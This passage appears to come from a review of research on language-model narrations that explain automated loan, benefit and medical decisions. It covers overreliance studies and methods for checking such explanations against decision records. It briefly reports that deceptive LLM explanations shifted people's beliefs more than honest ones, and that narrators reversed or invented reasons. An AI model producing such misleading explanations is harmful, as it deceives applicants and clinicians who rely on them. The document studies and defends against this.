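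Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 points at most, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise. But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time, while the laypeople started at 69.7 percent. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions. If they did about as well on those cases as on the others, wrong advice could have overturned only around 44 correct answers across all 153 physicians.

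The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. With the classifier's help, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, though they often listed the right disease second or third. They may have been reluctant to put any of its suggestions first, right or wrong. They gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from GPT-4V's text (17.7 points), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

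The 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians provide better evidence for the value of expertise. They followed the classifier more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. GPT-4V's text also seems to have given physicians a better sense of when they were right, which can help them decide when to ask a colleague. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI.

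Xu and colleagues labelled participants "deferential" if they never gave a correct answer when the classifier was wrong. Deferential laypeople were right 65.8 percent of the time without AI, compared with 72.5 percent for the others, which suggests that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. But part of this gap comes from the definition, because someone who would have misjudged both of the photographs the classifier got wrong without AI counts as deferential even if they ignored the classifier.

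### A chat assistant for loan decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether letting readers question the narrator helps them notice a weak explanation. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was right 70 percent of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore derived evidence, including SHAP values and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. They used a dashboard, a chat with scripted questions, a scripted chat that steered them towards the factors they had relied on themselves, or a free conversation with GPT-4, which could run the same analyses and put the results into words.

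| | Final accuracy | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat with steering | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

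People who talked to GPT-4 spent almost three times as long as those who saw only the prediction, but were about as accurate. They were also the most likely to give up a correct answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have done better by accepting all the model's predictions.

The results do not support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface improved understanding. Understanding did not differ significantly between people who used the dashboard and people who used the scripted chats, and the GPT-4 group did worst on the one objective measure. That measure compared the three factors people gave for their own decision with the model's most important factors, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would also score low.

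He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. A conversation could strengthen the illusion because every question gets a fluent answer. The evidence against GPT-4 is weaker than the evidence against explanations in general, because the researchers added the GPT-4 group after planning the study, each person saw only about three wrong predictions, and the difference between the GPT-4 group's 11 percent and the scripted chat's 23 percent was not significant.

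### False explanations of correct decisions

In these two studies, the danger came from wrong predictions. A narrator can also wrongly explain a correct decision, as in the version of Ana's letter that gave her income as the reason. Readers then have less reason to look closely, since the outcome seems correct.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which most people who saw a flawed explanation of a correct decision tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the decision.

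These errors can also affect what people learn. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style. They worked without help, with an AI's advice alone, or with advice and either correct or incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations of correct advice left people worse at the task after the AI's help ended. Similarly, a benefits clerk who repeatedly reads that claims were refused because of income, when the reason was savings, could start giving applicants bad advice.

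*AI Knows Best?* reports that readers were more likely to question a decision when a written explanation conflicted with a visual one. Designers could therefore print a chart of the attributions next to the letter. If the letter presents a high income as a problem and the chart shows that income lowered the risk, the applicant can see the contradiction. But if the attributions themselves were wrong, the chart and the letter would agree, and the same research suggests that matching errors in text and images can doubly mislead people.

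Someone may also write a misleading explanation on purpose. In a preregistered online experiment, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*When AI Persuades*, 2026) found that people were easiest to mislead if they were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI a great deal.

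### Radiologists who benefited from detailed reasoning

The strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. Each of the other groups received one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which were a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

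| | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only for the comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who received little or no explanation. They did better partly because they accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often, and perhaps also because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

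The researchers tried to separate these effects in two ways. The reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. This comparison leaves out many of the cases in which the format could have made a difference, so it doesn't settle the question.

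Even on a cautious reading, the radiologists did better than the laypeople, because a detailed explanation did not make them noticeably more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. However, GPT-4 produced both the diagnosis and the reasoning. If a language model explained another program's diagnosis, the radiologist might be checking reasoning that played no part in that diagnosis.

Other specialists have gained a little from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 percent with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations as well. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

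### Why some readers benefit more than others

Expertise helps, but it doesn't reliably keep people from being misled. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI's systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

An expert also needs something in the explanation to check. According to LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the radiology researchers work, the step-by-step texts described features of the image, clinical signs and reasons for excluding other diagnoses. A radiologist can compare each of these with the scan and knows what it implies. The laypeople could compare GPT-4V's remark about asymmetry with the photograph but did not know what the asymmetry implied. A loan applicant needs no special training to understand a savings limit, but one who reads that her "credit mix" raised the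 risk has nothing to check the claim against and lacks the training to interpret it.

The format matters too. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first in a list of five than when it was the only one given, although a list looks more balanced. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues suggest that a list makes people feel that it covers every possibility. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and with only 20 cases, each rate depends on a handful of wrong diagnoses. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with narrations that list several possible grounds for a refusal, since the true one may not be among them.

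In some tasks, readers have very little information to check an explanation against. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each of 20 decisions whether they had been right, feedback that few clerks ever get, but explanations still did not make participants more accurate. The tables they saw listed facts like a student's age and family circumstances, which are not enough to determine whether the student passed.

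*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with advice that draws on several kinds of data. With explanations, people accepted 74.6 percent of correct advice, up from 69.9 percent without them, but they still overruled only about 40 percent of wrong advice. The researchers warn against reading this as better judgment, because the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

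### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal is to have operators write down their own decision before they see the system's. Xu and colleagues recommend this for clinicians. In their study, more people were deferential when they saw the prediction first. The largest rise was 19 percentage points, among physicians who read GPT-4V's text. There were only about 19 physicians for each combination of explanation and order, so this rise amounts to around four people. Among laypeople, the average rise was 8.4 points and not significant. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group.

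Deciding first also failed to protect people in other experiments. In the study by He and colleagues, all participants judged the application before they saw the prediction, and those who talked to GPT-4 still gave up most of their correct answers when the model disagreed. The medical students in Wuhan had also decided before they read GPT-4o's advice.

Some evidence favours showing the advice early. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that accuracy rose whether doctors consulted the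 AI during their reasoning or after it.

More demanding versions may work better. *To Trust or to Think* found that cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think harder about advice, reduced overreliance. Whatever its effect on accuracy, deciding first also leaves a record of what the operator thought, so a bank can later count how often its loan officers abandoned a correct judgment.

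### Showing the sources

A narration can link each reason to a document, such as the regulation that sets a savings limit. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sources help doctors judge an answer. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could change their own answer.

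Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The sources were also a useful sign of whether the model was right. When most of the physicians who rated the sources saw support in at least one, the model was right on 92.9 percent of questions, compared with 65.8 percent when they did not.

When the model was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians who had started with the correct answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases. When they saw no support in the sources, they kept it in 23 of 25. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found support because the answer had already convinced them. But the difference is large for specialists who had first decided for themselves.

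For a rule engine, a designer can reduce this risk by linking to the exact rule that fired and the figure it used, which gives the clerk two short items to compare. A link to a forty-page regulation would make the letter look better supported, but a busy clerk couldn't realistically check it. If the narrator chose the link itself, it might also pick a provision that the engine never applied.

### Arguments for and against

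Another option is to give the reader arguments both for and against the decision. One experiment compared this with several ordinary kinds of explanation for a language model's answers. The participants could not verify the answers themselves. The ordinary explanations made them accept more answers, right or wrong, and only the paired arguments made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

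The steered chat designed by He and colleagues drew on a related idea, that a system should offer evidence for and against a person's own view. It prompted people to examine the factors they had relied on, but did not significantly improve their trust or their judgment of when to follow the model. The two results don't really conflict, because comparing your own reasons with a model's is different from reading the best case against its answer.

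This approach suits some decision components better than others. Feature attributions usually include factors for and against a decision, so a narrator could faithfully argue both sides of Nadia's case. A rule engine that refuses someone for exceeding a savings limit has no opposing evidence to report, so a narrator required to give a counterargument would have to make one up.

### Plainer wording, warnings or no explanation

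Toning down the language does not seem to solve the problem. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The most exaggerated explanations had no significant effect, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. About 30 percent of participants were more accurate than the AI, both with the prediction alone and with the neutral explanation. With the two persuasive styles, the share was 23 or 24 percent, though that difference could be due to chance.

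Some evidence suggests that warnings help. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people judge when to rely on a language model. Other measures reduced overreliance but made people slower, which matters when someone has many files to review.

Designers can also leave the explanation out. The physicians in the dermatology study did best when they saw only the prediction, although the difference was not significant, while the radiologists gained most from detailed reasoning. The two groups had different tasks and used different systems, so their results don't support a general rule. Zewe describes a compromise in which the user first proposes a diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider, but the study did not test it.

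A bank could try any of these arrangements with its loan officers and measure which one helps them catch the most mistakes. It has less freedom with applicants, because the law often entitles them to the reasons. Leaving out the explanation would protect applicants from being persuaded by a wrong one, but they would also lose the kind of information Ana used to find the council's outdated limit.

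## Checking the text against the record, claim by claim

Readers miss many wrong explanations because they have nothing to compare them with. The organisation that made the decision has the record. Before anyone reads the narration, a program can run a *claim check*, which compares each statement in the text with the record or the derived evidence.

### The steps

1. Save the facts of the decision in a fixed form: the outcome, the score and threshold, and each factor with its value, direction and rank, or each rule with its limit and result. Mark the factors that every explanation must mention.
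2. Split the narration into statements, each about one factor or rule.
3. Have a language model, the *extractor*, turn each statement into a row giving the factor, value, direction, rank and rule cited. It leaves a cell empty if the text gives nothing for it. Don't show it the record, or it may fill in the right answer instead of the one in the text.
4. Use ordinary code to compare each filled cell with the record.
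5. Flag any statement that has no counterpart in the record, and any required factor that the text omits.
6. If there are no flags, accept the text. Otherwise send the list of errors to the narrator for a revision and go back to step 2.
7. After two failed revisions, send a fixed template instead.

Suppose Nadia's lender requires every letter to mention the three factors with the largest attributions, and the narrator writes:

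> Your predicted risk was 0.51, and we refuse applications at 0.50 or above. The main reason was your other debts, followed by the four months you have spent in your current job. Your eleven years with the same bank also raised your risk, because long-standing customers tend to overestimate what they can afford.

| Subject | What the extractor finds in the text | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
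| Score and threshold | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.51 and 0.50 | Correct |
| Other debts | Raised the risk, rank 1 | Raised the risk (+0.10), rank 2 | Wrong rank |
| Time in job | 4 months, raised the risk, rank 2 | 4 months, raised the risk (+0.14), rank 1 | Wrong rank |
| Years with the bank | 11 years, raised the risk | 11 years, lowered the risk (−0.07) | Wrong direction |
| Habits of long-standing customers | A general theory | Nothing | Unsupported |
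| Missed payments | Nothing | None, lowered the risk (−0.09), rank 3 | Required factor missing |

The narrator can use this list to replace the last two sentences with text that passes the check: "The main reason was the four months you have spent in your current job, followed by your other debts. Your record of never missing a payment and your eleven years with the same bank counted in your favour."

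The comparison in step 4 needs a few conventions. *Anchor and Check* (2026), a method for reconciling answers from different language models, strips units and thousands separators from numbers and accepts those that agree within a tolerance. A lender has to choose the tolerance carefully. With a tolerance of 0.01, the check will accept a letter that gives the score of Nadia's neighbour Piotr as 0.50 instead of 0.49, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

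For a rule engine, the rows contain rules and their results. The false sentence about Tomas's benefit, "Your income and savings are too high", has to be split into two rows because the trace confirms the part about savings and contradicts the part about income.

### How reliable the extraction is

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed this extraction method for narrations of SHAP values. They gave GPT-4o a narration and a description of the features, and it returned the rank, sign and value of each feature in the narration. It also returned any "assumption", a general theory given in the narration to explain a feature's effect, like the one about long-standing customers.

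To test the method, they shuffled the SHAP values among the features before giving them to the narrator, which produced 60 texts with wrong ranks or signs. The check flagged all 60. They also ran it on 60 texts that team members had written by hand, and it flagged eight. Seven of these contained mistakes or wording too vague to interpret, and one was a false alarm. If the other 52 were correct, the check wrongly flagged one correct text in 53. The seven flawed texts suggest that an organisation should check explanations written by its staff too.

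The shuffled texts were a fairly easy test, because shuffling four values usually causes several errors in the same text and the check only had to find one. The test doesn't show how often the extractor would miss a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct letter, which is the more likely error in practice.

In their study of fairness, Van den Bulck and colleagues used an extractor from a company that made none of the narrators, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. They checked 100 random extractions by hand, five for each combination of narrator and dataset, and found 94 fully correct. The errors in the other six were three wrong values, one wrong sign, one mistake about which features were the top three, and one missed probability. Each letter has about ten items to extract, so the error rate per item was around 0.6 percent.

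That is accurate enough to compare narrators. Whether it is accurate enough to check individual letters depends on the narrator. One misread sign per 100 letters hardly matters with GPT-4o mini, which reversed almost one reason in every letter. Claude reversed only about four reasons per 100 letters, so as many as one in five alarms about its signs could be false. (This is a rough figure, since it rests on a single misread sign.)

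### Sending the errors back to the narrator

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) built a system that checks narrations this way and returns the errors to the narrator. They started with 100 narrations, each covering the SHAP values of four features, from five datasets on subjects such as exams, credit and strokes. They had generated four batches and chose the worst to leave room for improvement.

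The best results came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only a list of which features had a wrong rank, sign or value:

| | Before revision | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts flagged, out of 100 | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Rank accuracy | 90.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Sign accuracy | 95.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Value accuracy | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

In other versions, a program added instructions on how to correct each error, or a further language model also gave advice on style. The table shows how many of the 100 texts the check still flagged after two revisions:

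| Language model | List of errors | Errors with corrections | Errors, corrections and style advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

Three of the models clearly did better with corrections. But even Claude failed to fix one credit narration when the feedback marked the value for savings as wrong without giving the right one. Corrections can also address the wrong problem. One text listed its four features in the right order but introduced the least important with "most critically". The program's instruction was to reorder the sentences and change nothing else, so the phrase stayed.

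Style advice undid much of the improvement. For instance, the model that gave the advice recommended grouping the favourable factors together, which broke the order of importance. It also sometimes recommended reversing a factor's stated effect to match common sense. Designers who want a language model to polish the text should therefore have it do so before the claim check.

When He and Martens allowed up to nine revisions, most models stopped improving after two. At the end, the check still flagged 27 of the 500 texts (100 from each of five models). He and Martens attribute 23 of the 27 to extraction mistakes, so those texts were arguably correct. Typically, the text called one effect "slight" and another "minor", which left their order unclear.

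They also tried having five models extract the information and vote. This reduced Claude's flagged texts from three to one but made some of DeepSeek's results worse, because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the others outvoted it. The vote was still wrong for 18 texts in the Claude-based systems, although at least one of the five models had extracted the right information from 14 of them. Making the text clearer may be easier. In some revisions, Claude replaced vague wording with phrases like "the second most impactful factor", and the extraction mistakes disappeared.

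Longer explanations are harder to correct. With eight features instead of four, GPT-5's rank accuracy after two revisions was 83 percent instead of 97.

The study's main weakness is that these figures count flagged texts, and the number of wrong texts may be different. Except in the tests with voting, each system used the same language model as narrator and extractor. The versions without style advice also stopped revising a text once the extractor found no errors. He and Martens deliberately did not look for errors that the check had missed, relying on the earlier test, with its easy shuffled texts, as evidence that such errors are rare. If the extractor overlooks a mistake in the first round, the letter will go out with that mistake in it. A bank using such a system should have someone read a random sample of the accepted letters.

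### A four-layer audit

A pass rate means little unless readers know what the check covered. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a model with about two billion active parameters to advise American high-school students. The model estimates how much taking advanced mathematics would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college, explains the estimate, and recommends whether to take the course.

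The small model learned from a statistical estimator's results and about 7,300 explanations of them, which a larger language model wrote and repaired until they passed an audit. It isn't a narrator in the strict sense, because it produces the estimate as well as the text. But the audit's four layers would suit a hybrid system too:

| Layer | What it checks | What it can catch | Result for 1,834 real students |
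|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The average effect, the contributions and an unexplained remainder add up to the estimate, and every number in the text matches this calculation | Invented numbers, wrong signs | 98.8% passed |
| Factors | The factors in the text are the influential ones | A correct description of a trivial factor | The top factor matched the estimator's for 81% |
| Decision | The recommendation matches the right one, or the estimator's if the right one is unknown | A good explanation that ends in the wrong advice | 98.1% matched |
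| Harm | The model does not recommend the course to students it would harm | The most dangerous wrong advice | Unknown, because nobody knows a real student's true effect |

The abstract reports that 98.8 percent of explanations passed the audit, but this figure covers only the numbers. The audit also compares the text with the small model's own calculation instead of the estimator's, so an explanation that accurately described a miscalculation would pass.

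The 98.1 percent is even less informative, because the small model recommended the course to all 1,834 students. The estimator recommended it to 98.1 percent of them, and the small model missed all 34 exceptions.

Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. In the hardest simulation, almost everyone benefited from the simulated programme and the small model learned from a realistic, imperfect estimator. The model's explanations passed the check on numbers 99.8 percent of the time, but about a quarter of the factors they cited had no influence on the benefit, and the model recommended the programme to every student it would harm. A claim check covers only the first two layers, so an organisation has to check its decisions separately.

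### What the claim check can miss

Checking only the statements in the text can't reveal omissions. Under the rule He and Martens use, a missing value even counts as correct, so a narrator that had written the wrong number of absences could pass by changing it to "many absences". Checking the text against a list of required factors reveals any that are missing, and a lender can also require exact values.

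True statements can still mislead readers. Suppose Nadia's letter correctly describes the three most important factors in one sentence, then spends a paragraph on the size of the loan, which ranked fifth out of six. Every row would pass, but she would probably conclude that the size of the loan was the main problem. A program could limit how much text each factor gets, but only a test with readers would show what they conclude from the letter.

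The word "because" can link a decision to a factor, which the record may support, or to a theory about the world, which the record usually can't. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to check such theories by measuring their *perplexity*, which is how unlikely the wording is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 theories by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. They then reversed the signs in the SHAP tables, which forced narrators to explain absurd effects. Perplexity did not rise reliably, and it fell for two of the four narrators, perhaps because they made the absurd theories sound as natural as they could. The researchers He and Martens also tried perplexity and abandoned it.

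Even a perfect plausibility check would not solve this problem. People who change jobs often may be worse at repaying loans, but that doesn't show the model treated Nadia's four months in her job as a sign of it. It is safer to restrict what the narrator can write. Pan and colleagues let their larger model interpret a factor only with phrases that a program had derived from the estimator, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits". Half of the ten factors got no phrase because they were categories, like the type of school, so the model could give only their values and effects.

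Splitting a text into rows also loses the connections between its statements. GPT-4o's explanation of the degree plan mentioned all eight constraints but implied that the student had to take two courses when one was enough. An extractor that made a row for each constraint would find all eight and accept the text.

### Asking another language model to judge the text

A language model could read the record and the narration together and judge whether they match. This is easier to set up than a claim check and could catch the mistake about the two courses. But Lukassen and colleagues cite research showing that such judges favour texts that are longer, in a particular position or from their own model family. The research also shows that they are worse at verifying numbers than at assessing general qualities.

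Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open models as judges of summaries. In most of the experiments, the two summaries in a pair were paraphrases with the same content, so a good judge should have called them equal, but the models almost never did. When the researchers attached false labels about who had written each summary and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time. Padding one summary with redundant text or giving it a more confident tone shifted 4 to 11 percent of verdicts in its favour.

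Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made them call equal summaries equal much more often, but also made them more easily swayed by padding and a confident tone. They did better when they first wrote notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. With this method, they recognised equal summaries 82 to 94 percent of the time, changed their verdicts after 5 to 22 percent of label corrections, and shifted by at most 2 percent in response to padding or tone.

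The models were small and judged only summaries, so stronger judges may do better. Still, the result supports the design of the claim check, in which the extractor also writes down what the text states before anything assesses it. The claim check goes further by using code for the assessment.

Studies have found different levels of agreement between language-model judges and people. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which used only 30 documents, the judges reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert on whether extracts justified a court's decision, and they often disagreed with one another about the same document. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found high agreement on whether explanations of software failures covered the cause and suggested a useful action, but tested only 24 explanations with 12 people. Agreement with people is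 also a weak standard for faithfulness unless those people have seen the record.

A judge is most useful for checking what the rows leave out, such as tone, emphasis and the links between statements. A lender could use it to choose which letters a person reads, and use code to check the numbers and signs.

### Translating the text into logic

A formal checker could catch the mistake about the two courses by translating the narration into logical formulas and using a solver to test whether they follow from the rules and facts. The rules would contain "Programming Techniques *or* Object Oriented Programming", so the solver would find that the student doesn't need both.

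The solver is exact, so errors come mainly from the translation, which a language model usually does. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common errors, such as adding or dropping a "not", confusing "all" with "some", and reversing an if-then statement. Translations can also omit or invent statements. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a paper on software verification, notes that a bad translation can make a correct statement look wrong or hide an error in a faulty one.

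Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a formal checker for language models' answers. AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the 99 percent figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). No one seems to have tested this figure independently. It also isn't clear how many wrong answers the checker accepts, because it could recognise nearly every correct answer and still accept many wrong ones.

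Academic work offers better evidence about the translation step, though not about narrations. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate Texas laws on transport and wildlife into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A formal tool then tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Even after repairs, an automated measure found that rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as rules that passed. Failing the test is therefore a useful warning, but a model that misreads a law the same way twice will pass it.

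*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) argued that no automated system could verify such translations with high certainty. It criticised a reported accuracy of 97 percent because a language-model judge had decided which translations were correct. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) found that mechanical checks can catch mistakes in translated mathematics that every language-model judge missed, but these checks work only for complete proofs and for statements that a program can test with numbers.

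*FOL-Proof* (2026) avoids the judge by comparing the translation with the output of a conventional program that analyses English grammar. It was almost perfectly accurate on three well-known reasoning benchmarks and a new set of deliberately difficult cases. When it was used to filter translations for a reasoning system, every answer the system gave was correct, though the system could leave problems unanswered. The well-known benchmarks consist mostly of short, computer-generated sentences, much simpler than those in a typical letter. But designers can tell a narrator to write short, regular sentences, and a rule engine's rules are already in a formal language, so only the narration would need translating.

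### Fixed templates

Designers can avoid most of this checking by filling in a template. Nadia's letter could read:

> Your score was 0.51. We refuse applications with a score of 0.50 or more. These factors raised your score, starting with the largest: time in your current job (4 months), other debts, size of the loan. These factors lowered it: no missed payments, time with your bank (11 years), savings.

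The program copies every value, direction and rank from the record, so it can't reverse a sign or make up a theory. The same record always produces the same text, and a lawyer can approve the wording once for all applicants. Templates can still be wrong if a programmer accidentally swaps the two lists. Such a mistake affects every letter, but it is easier to find than a language model's scattered errors, and correcting it once fixes all future letters.

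Readers would get somewhat less fluent text and no explanation tailored to their questions. For Nadia's refusal, the loss seems small. Martens and colleagues found that people understood SHAP values better as stories than as raw numbers. This doesn't settle how much readers would lose, because a clear template is also much easier to read than raw numbers.

The loss is greater when cases vary a lot, because designers must either write many templates or use wording too general to help. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes five sample records that the developers of a standard for decision records generated from a template. All five passed every automatic check, but their sections on how to challenge a decision were worded identically. Someone disputing a label got the same instructions as someone disputing the approval of a piece of software. Checking the records one at a time could not have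 detected this repetition.

Templates also can't answer unexpected questions, such as whether Nadia's new job would still count against her in six months. A language model can only guess at the answer unless the lender runs the predictive model again.

A template is better when the record is short, as in most refusals by a rule engine, or when the organisation can run only a small language model. It is also safer when the evidence contradicts common sense, because that is when narrators are most likely to change the evidence. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed all the signs in the SHAP tables, narrators restored the original direction for 15 to 31 percent of the features. The program can't always detect such evidence in advance, but a wrong sign that remains after two revisions is a good indication of it.

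For other decisions, a lender can use a narrator and send the template instead when the narrator's letter fails the check. Rejecting a correct letter does little harm, because the applicant still gets an explanation, only in stiffer wording. But if the check accepts a wrong letter, the applicant may spend months fixing something that was never a problem. The lender should therefore set the check to reject doubtful wording, even if it sends more templates as a result.

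## Testing the explanation by re-running the decision component

A record describes what happened to one application. Letters often also contain statements about hypothetical applications, and a lender can test those statements only by changing an input and running the decision component again.

### Statements that no log can settle

Suppose Nadia's letter ends, "If you had asked for a tenth less, we would have approved the loan." The record contains her score, the limit and the attributions, but no score for a smaller loan. The lender can quickly get that score by lowering the amount and running the model again.

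The word "because" often implies a similar claim. If the letter gives Nadia's four months in her job as the reason for the refusal, she will assume that more time in the job would have changed the result. The attribution of +0.14 doesn't establish that, because it compares her prediction with average predictions, not with the prediction she would get a year later. Even a complete trace may not show whether a change would have altered the result. Ana's trace confirms that the engine refused her because of her savings, but with lower savings it would still have refused her because of her income.

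The advice in a letter can usually be tested this way too. Re-running the model once would have shown whether it would approve the 18-month loan that Claude recommended to the German applicant.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used re-runs to find the causes of language models' mistakes. In one case, a model explaining a piece of code stated the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so they could attribute it to the names, which they could not have done by reading the original response alone.

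### Predicting ten changed applications

Re-runs can also measure how much a whole narration conveys about the decision model. An *observer*, either a person or a language model, sees Nadia's application and the refusal and predicts what the decision model would decide on several changed versions of the application. The observer then reads the narration and predicts again. The lender runs the decision model on the changed versions and counts the correct predictions in each round.

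Suppose the narration gives Nadia's score and the limit, then her time in the job as the main reason and her other debts as the next. It adds that her payment record and her eleven years with the bank counted in her favour. The results might look like this, with wrong predictions in italics:

| | Changed application | Model's decision | Prediction without the narration | Prediction with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
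| 1 | Two years in her job | Approve | *Refuse* | Approve |
| 2 | Half the other debts | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | A loan one tenth smaller | Approve | *Refuse* | Approve |
| 4 | One missed payment | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 | Two years with the bank | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 6 | One month in her job | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 7 | No savings | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 8 | Two years in her job, but three missed payments | Refuse | Refuse | *Approve* |
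| 9 | Twenty years with the bank (the model gives no extra credit after ten) | Refuse | *Approve* | *Approve* |
| 10 | No other debts, but a loan one fifth larger | Approve | *Refuse* | Approve |

The observer gets six right without the narration and eight with it. Two formulas summarise the improvement:

> gain = accuracy with the narration − accuracy without it
>
> normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

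The gain is 20 percentage points. The normalised gain is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50 percent, so the narration halved the number of errors the observer made. It corrected three predictions but made the one in row 8 wrong, where the observer assumed the main reason was the only one that mattered.

Ten cases are far too few. Even an observer who predicted "refuse" every time would get six right, so the lender needs a better balance of approvals and refusals. A false statement can also leave the total unchanged. If the narrator had written that Nadia's eleven years with the bank raised her risk, the observer would probably have got row 5 wrong and row 9 right, and the score would still be eight. Several cases that vary only her time with the bank would expose the error.

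### From simulatability to language models' explanations

This test comes from research on *simulatability*, or how well a person can predict a system's behaviour on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two versions that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, which Nadia's example follows, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input.

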